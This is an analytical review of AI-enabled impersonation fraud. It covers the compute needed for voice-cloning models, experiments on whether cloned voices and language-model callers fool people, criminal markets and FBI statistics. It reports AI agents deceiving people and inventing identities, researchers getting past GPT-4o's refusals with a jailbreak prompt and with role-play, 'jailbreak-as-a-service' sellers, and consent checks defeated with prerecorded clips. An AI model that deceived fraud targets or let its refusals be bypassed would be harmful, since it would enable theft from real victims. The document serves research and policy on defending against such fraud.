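Zhu and colleagues used 8 chips for 9.66 days, or 9.66 × 86,400 = 834,624 seconds. The other two terms are assumptions. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and its peak speed in the number format they used is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips rarely reach their peak because they spend time waiting for data, so 40% is a fairly generous share. This gives:

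8 × 834,624 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

EU and American rules use training-compute thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which duties apply to a model. OmniVoice's training used about 38, 3,800 and 38,000 times less compute than these thresholds. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, rather than at the assumed share of it, training would have used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 15 times less than the lowest threshold.

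This estimate is probably too high. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of text or sound, that the model processes. Zhu and colleagues made 2 million training updates with 8,192 tokens on each chip. If each update used one such batch per chip, the model processed 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Multiplying by six and by 0.6 billion parameters gives roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fifth of the first estimate. The rule omits some kinds of computation, so the true figure may lie between the two.

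Both estimates leave out a potentially much larger amount of computing, which went into training the language model that OmniVoice is built on. Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, because its knowledge of language helps make the speech intelligible. *VoxCPM* (2025) also describes starting from a small language model, and used 40 H100 chips for training. By the same rule of thumb, training a language model of 0.6 billion parameters on about 28 trillion tokens takes 10²³ FLOP, and developers now train small models on tens of trillions of tokens. The speech training may therefore account for only a few per cent of all the computing behind OmniVoice.

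ZONOS3-Mini is a useful check because its main network started from random values rather than from a trained language model. Clark and colleagues trained it on 4.5 trillion positions, their equivalent of tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per position, its 100 million active parameters required about 6 × 10⁸ × 4.5 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the higher estimate for OmniVoice. The codec and later fine-tuning would add to this. Counting all 886 million parameters as active overstates the work, but the total is still only 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. A good cloning model therefore doesn't have to begin with a language model, and its main training run can stay well below 10²³ FLOP.

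The run in *CLEAR* was smaller still. If an RTX 4090 has a peak of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and reached 40% of it, the six cards performed about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Commercial developers may use more computing. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) reports about ten days on 32 GPUs for the larger of its two models, which is about 320 chip-days, compared with 77 for OmniVoice.

### Puri's simulation of low-compute fraud

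A model is trained once, but a criminal has to run it each time they use it. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how much computing that takes. He argues that rules based on large amounts of computing miss the dangers of small models. He defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Using scores for more than 5,000 downloadable language models, he found that the model size needed to reach a given modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests, so the scores can exaggerate how useful the models are.

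He then simulated four campaigns based on real events or known types of fraud: phishing emails to a company's staff, fake nude images for extortion, a political botnet, and fraud with a cloned voice. In simplified notation, his formula is:

C = (I + S + R + L) ÷ T

I is the total work of generating images, S of turning text into speech, R of recognising speech and L of generating text, and T is the time available. Puri calculated C twice, once for arithmetic operations per second and once for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. He measured most of the tasks on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He used Stable Diffusion XL for images, Meta's MMS-TTS for speech, OpenAI's Whisper for speech recognition, and the language models Phi-2 and Mistral 7B.

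The simulation models cloned-voice fraud as a voice agent. Whisper transcribes 2 to 10 seconds of the victim's speech, a language model with 2 to 30 billion parameters writes a reply of 10 to 30 tokens, and MMS-TTS converts it to speech. All three steps must finish within one or two seconds. The speech step covers only three to five tokens, so the simulation seems to count only the opening words of each reply.

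Puri drew values at random from these ranges many times. He then widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for work he hadn't modelled and for more efficient software. For every campaign, a large part of the range fell within the limits of one V100 or one M2 Ultra, the processor in some Apple desktop computers. Ten V100s would cover even the upper ends of the ranges, and he estimates that such a system costs thousands of dollars second-hand.

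The language model is the most demanding part of an automated voice agent, since the speech generators described above are many times smaller. To write one token, a chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory. With 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes per token, so writing 20 tokens in 1.5 seconds requires about 190 gigabytes per second. A V100 can move roughly 900 gigabytes per second. With 30 billion parameters and 30 tokens in one second, the requirement rises to 1,800, more than either chip can manage. A fraudster who talks for himself through a voice converter doesn't need the language model.

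Puri's formula also leaves out how much data a chip can hold. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the largest V100 holds 32 gigabytes. Users can compress the parameters to fit, but this reduces quality somewhat.

Puri compared the computing used by the simulated frauds with that used by ordinary work, to see whether regulators could lower their computing limits. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10⁵ to 10⁶ TFLOP (trillions of operations), training an advertising recommendation system took 10⁶ to 10⁷, and recognising objects during four hours of driving took 10⁴ to 10⁵. Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre took 10 to 100, and screening a company's email took 100 to 1,000. He reports that each of these workloads needs more computing than any of the simulated frauds.

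That seems too strong. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 10,000 phishing emails of 300 tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 42,000 TFLOP, hundreds of times the top of Puri's range for the call centre. He also miscounts the tokens in the email figure, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million tokens, not 800,000, but correcting this doesn't close the gap. At the top of his ranges, 25,000 emails of 500 tokens from a model with 30 billion parameters would take 750,000 TFLOP, which is within his range for protein prediction. Generating 75,000 to 150,000 images for the extortion campaign would probably take even more. The comparison does hold for a single reply from the voice agent. His policy argument also largely holds, because a limit low enough to stop a call in a cloned voice or a modest phishing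 campaign would also restrict a good deal of research and business.

The study is also limited because MMS-TTS is a plain text-to-speech model that doesn't copy a particular person, and because Puri left out the work of adapting a model to the target's voice on the ground that some frauds don't need it. This omission is less serious now that two later models, OmniVoice and ZONOS3-Mini, can copy a new speaker from a short recording without further training. Even teaching a cloning model a new language can take little computing. *BanglaBox* (2026) reports 28 hours on one H100 for its main Bangla model.

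Puri also didn't simulate live video. Luo and colleagues partly fill this gap by timing a live face swap on one consumer graphics card. They didn't run a voice agent on the same card, though, and a fully automated video call would have to run both at once and keep the lips in sync with the sound.

The weakest assumption is that small models are good enough to carry out the frauds. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven this, but he cites experiments in which people struggled to recognise the output of small generators. His simulation measures only whether a chip could produce the replies in time, so it can't show whether a victim would stay on the line.

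He also considers the objection that limits on computing would at least keep criminals from working at scale. This objection has some force for campaigns that depend on thousands of messages or calls, but much less for a theft like Arup's, which required only one staged meeting and a few messages.

### Larger models that also speak or make video

Some developers are instead building much larger speech models. Clark and colleagues compared ZONOS3-Mini with Fish Audio Drama 3, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at each step. Speech recognition software got 4.7% of the words wrong in the larger model's speech and 6.7% in ZONOS3-Mini's. But ZONOS3-Mini scored higher on likeness to the speaker, at 81.2 against 78.6, and OmniVoice scored 83.1 with only 0.6 billion parameters. Zyphra ran this comparison on its own benchmark, and some models received a transcript of the reference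 recording while ZONOS3-Mini didn't. With those reservations, extra size seems to help more with speaking clearly across many languages than with sounding like a given person.

General-purpose models have also begun to generate speech. The same study includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made as few errors as ZONOS3-Mini on clean recordings in four languages. It used preset voices, so Clark and colleagues couldn't score it for likeness. A single general-purpose model could in principle generate both the words and the voice for frauds that don't depend on a familiar voice, such as calls from a supposed bank employee.

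Video depends more on large models. Luo and colleagues trained StreamingSwap for only 2,000 steps, but they started from DreamID-V, which is itself built on Wan, a large general video generator. The four H100 chips were therefore used for only the last stage of a much longer training process. Running such models also takes a lot of computing. DreamID-V processes frames at about a sixteenth of InSwapper's speed, partly because it redraws the whole picture to change one face. When Luo and colleagues limited the redrawing to a region around the face, they cut the computing by about three quarters and kept most of the quality.

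The benefit of the larger video models is hard to measure. On likeness, InSwapper scores as high as DreamID-V and higher than StreamingSwap, but Luo and colleagues argue that its faces look less real in the examples they show. StreamingSwap follows lighting and head movements slightly more closely. That could matter more in a half-hour call where the victim watches the screen closely than in a short one where a supposed finance chief gives instructions and leaves.

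## Experiments on whether people are fooled and what a language model adds

Researchers have played cloned voices and fake videos to volunteers to test whether people believe them, which likeness scores and frame rates don't measure. In most of these experiments, volunteers try to tell real recordings from artificial ones, which mainly tests the specialised voice or video generator. In a few others, a language model holds a conversation with people, and researchers record whether they comply with its requests.

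### Recognising a voice and noticing that it is synthetic

A listener can judge whether a voice belongs to a particular person and whether a machine produced it. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes voice conversion contests that score the two separately, as speaker identity and naturalness. A clone of a chief executive's voice has to pass both tests to fool a clerk who knows him, while a caller posing as an unknown bank employee only has to sound human.

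In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested each judgement on a different group of online volunteers. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, from each speaker's answers to just two prompts. In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, and 11% for clips of two different speakers paired because they sounded alike.

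In the naturalness test, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips were somewhat easier to judge, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

Different people took the two tests, so the results don't show how often one listener would recognise a voice and still suspect that it was machine-generated. The volunteers also knew each speaker only from a single short clip. Someone who has worked with the speaker for years might notice a wrong intonation, or might attribute it to a bad phone connection.

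*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with voices that ElevenLabs had invented. In the final experiment, 50 listeners in the UK heard 40 real speakers, clones of those speakers, and 40 invented voices matched for gender and accent. The listeners labelled 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices as human. A fraudster posing as a stranger might therefore fool more people with a clone of an unrelated real person than with an invented voice.

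The clones did much better here than in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, possibly because Lavan and colleagues gave the generator about four minutes of each speaker's voice. They also removed breaths and background noise from every clip, including the real ones. A criminal preparing a voicemail could clean up a clone in the same way, but real speech may sound less human than usual without breaths.

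Their two earlier experiments, also with 50 listeners each, used the same 40 real recordings. Listeners called 81% of these recordings human when the other clips were invented voices, but only 62% when the other clips were clones. People evidently judge a voice partly by comparison with the others they have just heard.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game and compared them with judgements from a 2021 version of the game.

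| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Speech generators tested | 13 | 138 |
| Correct on artificial clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Correct on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. But better fakes in the game could have made the real clips seem less real by comparison, as the clones did in the UK experiments, even if players trust their own phone calls as much as before. The two versions of the game also used different recordings.

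The results by type of generator are more informative about the tools available to criminals. Players caught 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, close to the 60.8% that Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs. They caught 65.9% of the clips from generators that predict compressed sound step by step, as the phone-sized ZONOS3-Mini does. Müller and Choong describe this family as dominant among open models. Because the difference is under five percentage points, a criminal may lose little by using free software. Players caught other types more often, including 76.8% of the clips from one family of newer open models.

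The game showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which would lower the scores for artificial clips. Players saw the right answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than fifteen. Müller also works for Resemble AI, whose speech generator is one of the commercial services in the study.

Older results are harder to compare because later papers quote them differently. Barrington and colleagues report that people were 73% accurate in a 2024 experiment by Warren and colleagues, while Puri gives about 60% for the experiment's artificial clips from the WaveFake dataset. Both figures are second-hand, but they could both be right because accuracy reportedly varied by dataset. The WaveFake clips came from small open generators, some with fewer than 10 million parameters. Barrington and colleagues also give 80% accuracy for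 what appears to be the 2021 game, but Müller, who ran it, reports 72.8%.

In the naturalness tests, at least half of the clips were artificial, and the participants knew that some would be. Outside the laboratory, most callers are who they say they are. Suppose that one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice and that people judged calls as they judged clips in the 2026 game, flagging 71.2% of artificial voices and 35.9% of real ones. Out of a million calls, they would flag 712 of the 1,000 clones and about 359,000 genuine calls, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. That many false alarms would be unworkable, so people presumably flag far fewer voices in daily life and miss more clones as a result.

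### Scam scripts and fake video

Most listening studies use neutral sentences, such as a description of a rainbow. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) instead used the opening lines of four scam calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and two ready-made voices from Play.ht, a commercial speech generator, read the same words in both tones. The scripts included "um"s and pauses so that both the men and the generator would produce them.

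The 22 participants labelled each of the 16 clips as human or AI, or said they were unsure. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. The researchers report an overall accuracy of 37.5% and call this worse than chance. That comparison is misleading because they counted "unsure" as wrong, and someone guessing between "human" and "AI" would never answer "unsure". Their separate measure of how well people could tell the two apart was near zero. This is a safer summary, but a rough one because there were so few people and clips.

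The participants' explanations are probably the most useful part of the study. Many took hesitations and filler words as signs of a real person, even though these were in the script. Some expected a call from a bank to be a machine because banks use automated systems. People who expect this might not suspect fraud when they notice that a voice is synthetic. The clips ended before the caller asked for anything, so the study can't show whether they would have.

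Experiments with video are less consistent. Barrington and colleagues cite some in which people did only slightly better than chance, and a large one on political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time. Many viewers' familiarity with how famous politicians talk may have helped. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues asked people to judge 40 videos in *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) and found that they overestimated their ability.

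All of these experiments used recorded clips, so they don't cover a face swap on a live call, where the viewer can ask the other person to turn his head. They are closer to the staged meetings in Hong Kong and Singapore, except that messages from a supposed superior had prepared the victims there. In the Singapore case of May 2026, the victim paid even though the lips were visibly out of sync with the sound. A careful viewer in a laboratory might well have caught that fake, so detection rates could understate how well a poor deepfake works on a victim who already expects to see the prime minister.

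### Phone calls run by a language model

The best test so far of whether people give information to an automated caller used ViKing, a voice agent built by researchers in Lisbon and described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers assembled ViKing from commercial services. Google's software transcribed the other person's speech, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, a frontier language model at the time, chose the reply, and ElevenLabs, a specialised generator, spoke it. The researchers used one of ElevenLabs' ready-made voices and did not clone anyone's voice.

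In one experiment, 240 people recruited online played a secretary at an invented company, each with a sheet of company information. Each participant took three calls without knowing that an automated agent was making them. Two of the calls were harmless. In the third, the agent posed as the head of a partner company, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or the secretary's social security number.

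The agent got the information from 124 participants, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. Of the 60 people told only to act professionally, 46 (77%) gave the information away, compared with 20 (33%) of the 60 told that criminals had already tricked the company by phone and that employees were responsible for protecting its information.

Most participants didn't think the caller sounded entirely human. When the researchers revealed afterwards that it was an AI, 82% said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some probably overstated how early they noticed, but even if only four-fifths of that 82% were right, about 158 people noticed early. Only 116 participants kept the information to themselves, so at least 42 of those 158 must have disclosed it, most likely when they already believed the caller was a machine.

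Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have given the information away, but the correlation was weak (0.195, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also rated the voice after learning about the deception, when those who had been tricked had a reason to call it convincing. The study therefore provides only slight evidence that a more realistic voice would have raised the success rate.

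It also does not show how much the language model added, because no human made the same calls. GPT-4-Turbo could improvise. When one participant asked for the caller's full name and email address, the model invented both. When another asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the model made up a name, and the participant ended the call. A trained human fraudster might have avoided this mistake, or might have made others.

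The clearest benefit of a language model to fraudsters is lower labour costs. An attempted attack cost about 39 cents, including 28 cents for ElevenLabs. The saving matters to a gang making thousands of calls, but hardly to one preparing a single theft of millions.

Figueiredo and colleagues also considered Meta's Llama and related open models. They chose OpenAI's because it replied faster, followed the context better and was more fluent, but they don't report success rates for the others. They did this work in the period of GPT-4-Turbo, and open models have improved a great deal since. The agent's faults, such as pauses of about two seconds and a tendency to interrupt, may also be a poor guide to what current models can do.

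In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o control of a web browser and instructions for five scams. GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model that can process and produce speech, so it supplied both the words and the voice without a specialised voice generator. In one scam, the agent called as "John from Bank of America", asked for the username, password and security code, logged in to the real website and transferred money. This took 26 actions and about three minutes.

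The agents completed 9 of 25 attempts (36%), with success rates from 20% for the bank transfer to 60% for stealing a Gmail login. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password. These figures don't measure persuasion, because a researcher played the victim and willingly gave the details. They suggest that a language model can carry out the online part of an account theft while it keeps talking. A human caller could do the same with an accomplice handling the online part. The team didn't test a smaller open model.

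OpenAI's models refused some requests in both projects. GPT-4o refused to handle login details in certain circumstances until Fang and colleagues added a standard prompt to get around these refusals. The model behind ViKing refused an explicit instruction to deceive people but complied when the researchers asked it to play a character who needed the information.

### A language model against human operators

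Measuring what a language model adds requires a comparison with people doing the same job without one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports such a trial, alongside interviews with members of romance-baiting syndicates. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in the syndicates' methods. The other was a language-model agent, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages and GPT-4o summarised earlier chats. The agent added typing errors, delayed its replies and went offline at night. Both models were frontier models, and the researchers did not test a smaller open one.

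On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human partners' requests, or about ten people compared with four. They also reported more trust in the model on questionnaires. Few seem to have seriously doubted that it was human during the week, but 20 of the 22 identified it once they learned that one partner was an AI. The same hindsight may have inflated the 82% in the ViKing experiment.

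The difference in compliance is large, but there are several reasons to interpret it cautiously. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job. The researchers note that these staff lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperation. Volunteers sent the model 70% to 80% of all their messages, so it may have won trust largely by being more attentive. That would still be useful to a criminal, because a tired worker handling dozens of chats can't give each victim the same attention.

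The trial is also more relevant to romance baiting than to impersonation fraud. The model had a week to establish a friendly relationship, whereas the supposed finance chief in the Arup theft gave orders and left. Patience and warmth probably matter less when the fraud relies on an employee's habit of obeying the boss.

Puri cites two results that bear on shorter messages. In one, phishing emails that Claude 3.5 wrote and tailored to the recipient were as persuasive as those written by human experts. If so, the model saved the expert's time but did not write a better email. In the other, open language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human comparison group, and matched many larger models. The second result is the most direct evidence here that a criminal might not need a frontier model to write the messages, though changing someone's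 political opinion is different from getting them to send money.

The table lists the parts used in the four experiments that involved scam scripts or conversations.

| Experiment | Source of the words | Source of the voice | Smaller open language model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatti and colleagues | Fixed scripts by the researchers | Specialised generator or human speakers | Not tested | Whether people could tell AI from human |
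| Figueiredo and colleagues | Frontier language model | Specialised generator, no clones | Considered, no success rates | Whether role-players revealed invented secrets |
| Fang and colleagues | Frontier model | The same model | Not tested | Whether the agent completed the theft |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Frontier language models or trained people | None, text only | Not tested | Trust, and whether people installed an app |

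No participant in any of these experiments had real money at risk. A participant playing a secretary loses nothing by giving away an invented password and may want to be helpful, which would raise the success rate. But she also isn't afraid of her boss, has no deadline, and hasn't received a convincing email beforehand, which would lower it. The 52% success rate in the ViKing experiment could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for real calls.

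### Varying the voice and the script separately

None of these experiments varies the voice and the source of the words independently and then measures whether people comply. Bhatti and colleagues come closest because they used human and synthetic versions of each script. But they wrote all the scripts themselves, used nobody's cloned voice and asked participants only whether the speaker was an AI. Someone may have run a fuller experiment, since companies already test their staff with fake phishing messages, but it would have to combine several elements that researchers have so far studied separately.

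In the simplest version of the experiment, employees of a company that had agreed to the test would get a call asking for an urgent payment. Half the calls would use a clone of the voice of an executive the employee knows, with the executive's permission, and the other half would use an unfamiliar voice, presented as that of the executive's colleague. In each half, a human caller would choose the words for some calls and a frontier language model for the others. Both would have the same facts about the company and make the same request. The company would block any payments, and the researchers would count how many employees tried to send one.

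The sound has to be equally good in all four groups. If the human spoke through a voice converter while the model used a text-to-speech generator, the human's natural timing would give him an advantage unrelated to his choice of words. The researchers could avoid this by transcribing the human's speech and having the same generator speak it, with a similar delay. They could then add a small open language model as a third source of words, to see whether a frontier model makes any difference.

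Write P for the share of employees who try to pay. The effect of the cloned voice is the average of two differences:

voice effect = ½ × [(P with clone and human words − P with other voice and human words) + (P with clone and model's words − P with other voice and model's words)]

Swapping voice and words in the formula gives the effect of the language model. If the clone raised the payment rate from 20% to 40% whether a human or the language model chose the words, the voice effect would be 20 percentage points and the language model's effect would be zero. The clone might also help more with one source of words than the other. A good clone might be less convincing with words from a model that talks unlike the executive than with words from a human who had studied his habits. Subtracting one of the two differences in the formula from the other would measure this.

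Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 33% of employees comply in the weaker condition, as in the most cautious group in the ViKing experiment, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 43%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they need about:

7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 366 people for each voice

That makes roughly 730 participants in total, and the same people can be used to compare words from a human with words from a model. Detecting a ten-point difference in how much the clone helps with each source of words takes about four times as many people, or nearly 3,000. The ViKing experiment had 240 participants and the trust trial had 22.

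A cheaper trial could use voicemails. The researchers would record the same request in a cloned voice and an unfamiliar one, using a script written by a person and another written by a language model, and send each employee one of the four recordings. This would leave out live conversation, where a language model contributes most, but the criminals in the Arup case also relied on a recording.

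## What criminal markets, misuse reports and fraud statistics show

The forums and messaging channels where criminals trade tools show some of the tools they choose for themselves, whereas in experiments researchers choose the voice generator and language model. Most published accounts of this trade come from companies that sell security products or threat intelligence, which gain when customers believe the threat is large. The advertisements these companies study are also unreliable, because fraudsters write them to sell tools. The accounts are therefore better evidence of which tools are on offer than of how often people use them, and they are most believable when a company plays a threat down.

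### Voice cloning for hire in 2023

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, searched criminal forums and channels for talk of voice cloning for its report *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023). It found criminals discussing ordinary voice-changing software in January 2015, and cloning as a method of attack from August 2019. By 2023 specialists were selling custom samples to other criminals. Some buyers paid $1,000 or more and complained that the quality didn't justify the price, and forums banned several sellers while the disputes went on.

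A subscription to a legitimate cloning platform rarely cost more than $5 a month at the time, so these buyers paid about 200 times as much for something they could in principle have made themselves. Criminals in Russia and neighbouring countries worried about obtaining paid accounts on the platforms. Others doubted that they could use the tools well as non-native English speakers, or clone voices in other languages. After widespread abuse, the voice company ElevenLabs had also restricted custom voices to paying customers. Recorded Future then saw more offers of stolen paid accounts and more interest in anonymous alternatives, most of which sounded more robotic.

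The analysts considered single recordings the most effective use of cloning, for example for extortion or impersonating an executive. Cloning didn't yet work in real time, so a criminal had to record answers in advance and hope the other person asked only the expected questions. The criminals who deceived Arup's employee eight months later also relied on recordings.

Several of these obstacles have since become much smaller. Live converters now add only a fraction of a second of delay, and free models can clone a voice in many languages. Criminals have less reason to hire a specialist, but it is unclear whether this has shrunk the trade or only lowered its prices.

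### Deepfake services at the end of 2025

Two and a half years later, Ciancaglini and Sancho found criminals offering deepfakes to order and prices falling steeply, with some services free. Their report for the security company Trend Micro, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, gives no number of sellers, buyers or victims, so it is hard to judge their claim that criminal AI now does harm on an "industrial scale".

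Some sellers offer ways to bypass the identity checks banks run when a customer opens an account remotely. Criminals combine stolen documents with a live face swap, and the sellers provide tutorials and customer support. The bank isn't paying anyone, so this isn't impersonation fraud in the sense used so far. But gangs need accounts to receive stolen money, so face-swap tools may also help them move it, a step where these tools otherwise have little use.

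Ciancaglini and Sancho also describe "virtual kidnappings", in which a parent or spouse hears a demand for ransom and what seems to be a relative in distress. This version needs very little cloned speech, because once the victim has heard a cry for help, the supposed kidnapper can do the talking in his own voice.

They are more cautious about large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which can make a scene from a written description. At the end of 2025 they saw computing requirements, usage restrictions and watermarks as obstacles for criminals, and said it was uncertain whether a new wave of attacks would follow. Sora is one of the few generators that Bengio and colleagues class as general-purpose AI. The deepfake services that criminals were already selling seem to have relied mainly on narrower tools for face swapping and voice cloning.

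### Language models with their limits removed

Criminals get language models in a different way, from sellers who since 2023 have advertised chatbots that supposedly have no safety limits. Ciancaglini and Sancho conclude that these sellers rarely, if ever, build their own models. The sellers take a commercial model, such as Google's Gemini or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and get round its limits with specially written instructions or extra training. They then sell access, which the researchers call "jailbreak-as-a-service".

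The researchers closely examined one such service, whose seller charged US$300 a month and claimed to run an uncensored model on local machines. The evidence strongly suggested that the service instead passed customers' requests to one or more mainstream models and hid where they went. Another service, free to use, relied on Gemini and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi-K2. A third seller, using the name of an early criminal chatbot called WormGPT, claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new model, but the researchers doubt this claim.

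Their explanation is that training a competitive language model takes so much computing, data and expertise that it is cheaper to misuse one a company has already paid for. This conclusion is fairly credible, partly because it contradicts the more frightening story that criminals build powerful models of their own. It is also the most direct evidence so far that some criminals use leading general-purpose models, whereas the markets for cloned voices and swapped faces provide no comparable evidence.

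Criminals who prefer leading models may not need them. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that anyone can download uncensored language models, though they consider these less powerful than a specially adapted Gemini. DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 can also be downloaded. A weaker model might be good enough to write a three-sentence payment request, particularly if Puri's evidence on how persuasive small models are in politics also applies to fraud. The difference in power probably matters more to people who write malicious software, and the US$300 service also sold a coding assistant. The researchers don't estimate what share of its customers commit impersonation fraud.

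### What each developer can see

The developer of a hosted language model can search users' requests for signs of crime, close the accounts involved and publish its findings. Ciancaglini and Sancho summarise two disclosures of this kind. Anthropic reported that a group with suspected links to China had used its Claude models to research targets, write targeted phishing messages and develop malicious scripts. In November 2025, Google described malware that requests new code from Gemini or Claude while it runs.

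Of these tasks, writing phishing messages is the most directly relevant to impersonation fraud. But both disclosures concern espionage or malware, and the summaries mention no cloned voice or face. Ciancaglini and Sancho also warn against assuming that ordinary criminals have the same needs or skills as a government-backed group.

Even if such a group did use a cloned voice, the language model's developer might not find out. For example, each part of the ViKing voice agent came from a different company. If criminals had built it, Google could have heard the person who answered the phone, OpenAI could have seen text asking for a password, and ElevenLabs could have seen the lines it turned into speech. None of them could have told from its own records how the whole fraud worked or whether anyone lost money.

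If the criminals had then replaced ElevenLabs with a downloaded model such as ZONOS3-Mini, no company would have had a record of the voice, because nobody monitors a generator on a private computer. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that when malicious software depends on a hosted model, the AI company can disable the software by revoking its access key. The company can't do this once a criminal has the model's files. The same applies to downloaded language models, so developers' reports will also miss criminals who manage with small ones.

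The cases in these developers' misuse reports therefore tend to involve language models, while those in police records tend to involve voice and face generators. A count of published cases from both sources would mostly reflect where people had looked rather than how often each kind of tool was misused.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the messages that people receive. In *The AI Deception Machine*, written testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, Winters (2026) cites a 2025 Columbia University finding that AI now generates half of all spam email. If that is right, many senders of bulk email use language models. But bulk email is very different from a message to a particular payments clerk, and the figure doesn't distinguish frontier models from small ones.

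### Consent checks at six voice-cloning companies

Companies that host voice generators could prevent some misuse by checking that the person in a recording has agreed to have their voice cloned. In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

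In IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), testers used existing audio of a colleague to test voice-cloning tools. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required them to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to clone the voice.

NBC Miami reports that, of the other two, Resemble AI asked the speaker to record live and Descript made the speaker read out a specific consent statement. The testers easily got past Resemble AI's check with a prerecorded clip. Descript's safeguard was the most effective. A criminal would find the statement hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service.

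Descript's check is weak, and a criminal needs only one lax service, so a strict check at one company protects few people unless its competitors are strict too. Even if all six companies improved their checks, criminals could still download a free model that has none. Better checks would probably stop careless and inexperienced criminals more often than organised gangs.

The test measured how easily someone could clone a voice without permission, not how often criminals do it with these products. It suggests that little had changed at ElevenLabs in the two years since 2023, when Recorded Future's analysts uploaded the voices of celebrities, politicians and executives to its service without difficulty. ElevenLabs restricts custom voices to paying customers, which at least creates a payment record that investigators can follow, unless the account is stolen.

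No one seems to have repeated the test on all six companies. The closest thing to a repeat is a July 2026 complaint in which the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate one of the six, Speechify. The federation alleges that users can still clone a voice from a few seconds of audio by doing little more than ticking a box. The allegation doesn't show whether the other five companies have improved.

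When the test came out, Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) quoted an executive at Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection, who said that the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". Government agencies have less commercial interest in the problem, but their statistics are much less specific about the tools.

### Complaints to the FBI that mention AI

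The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893,346,472. They accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received in 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

The table shows the types of fraud closest to impersonation, along with investment and employment fraud. The last column gives the share of each fraud type's losses that came from AI-related complaints.

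| Type of fraud | Complaints related to AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
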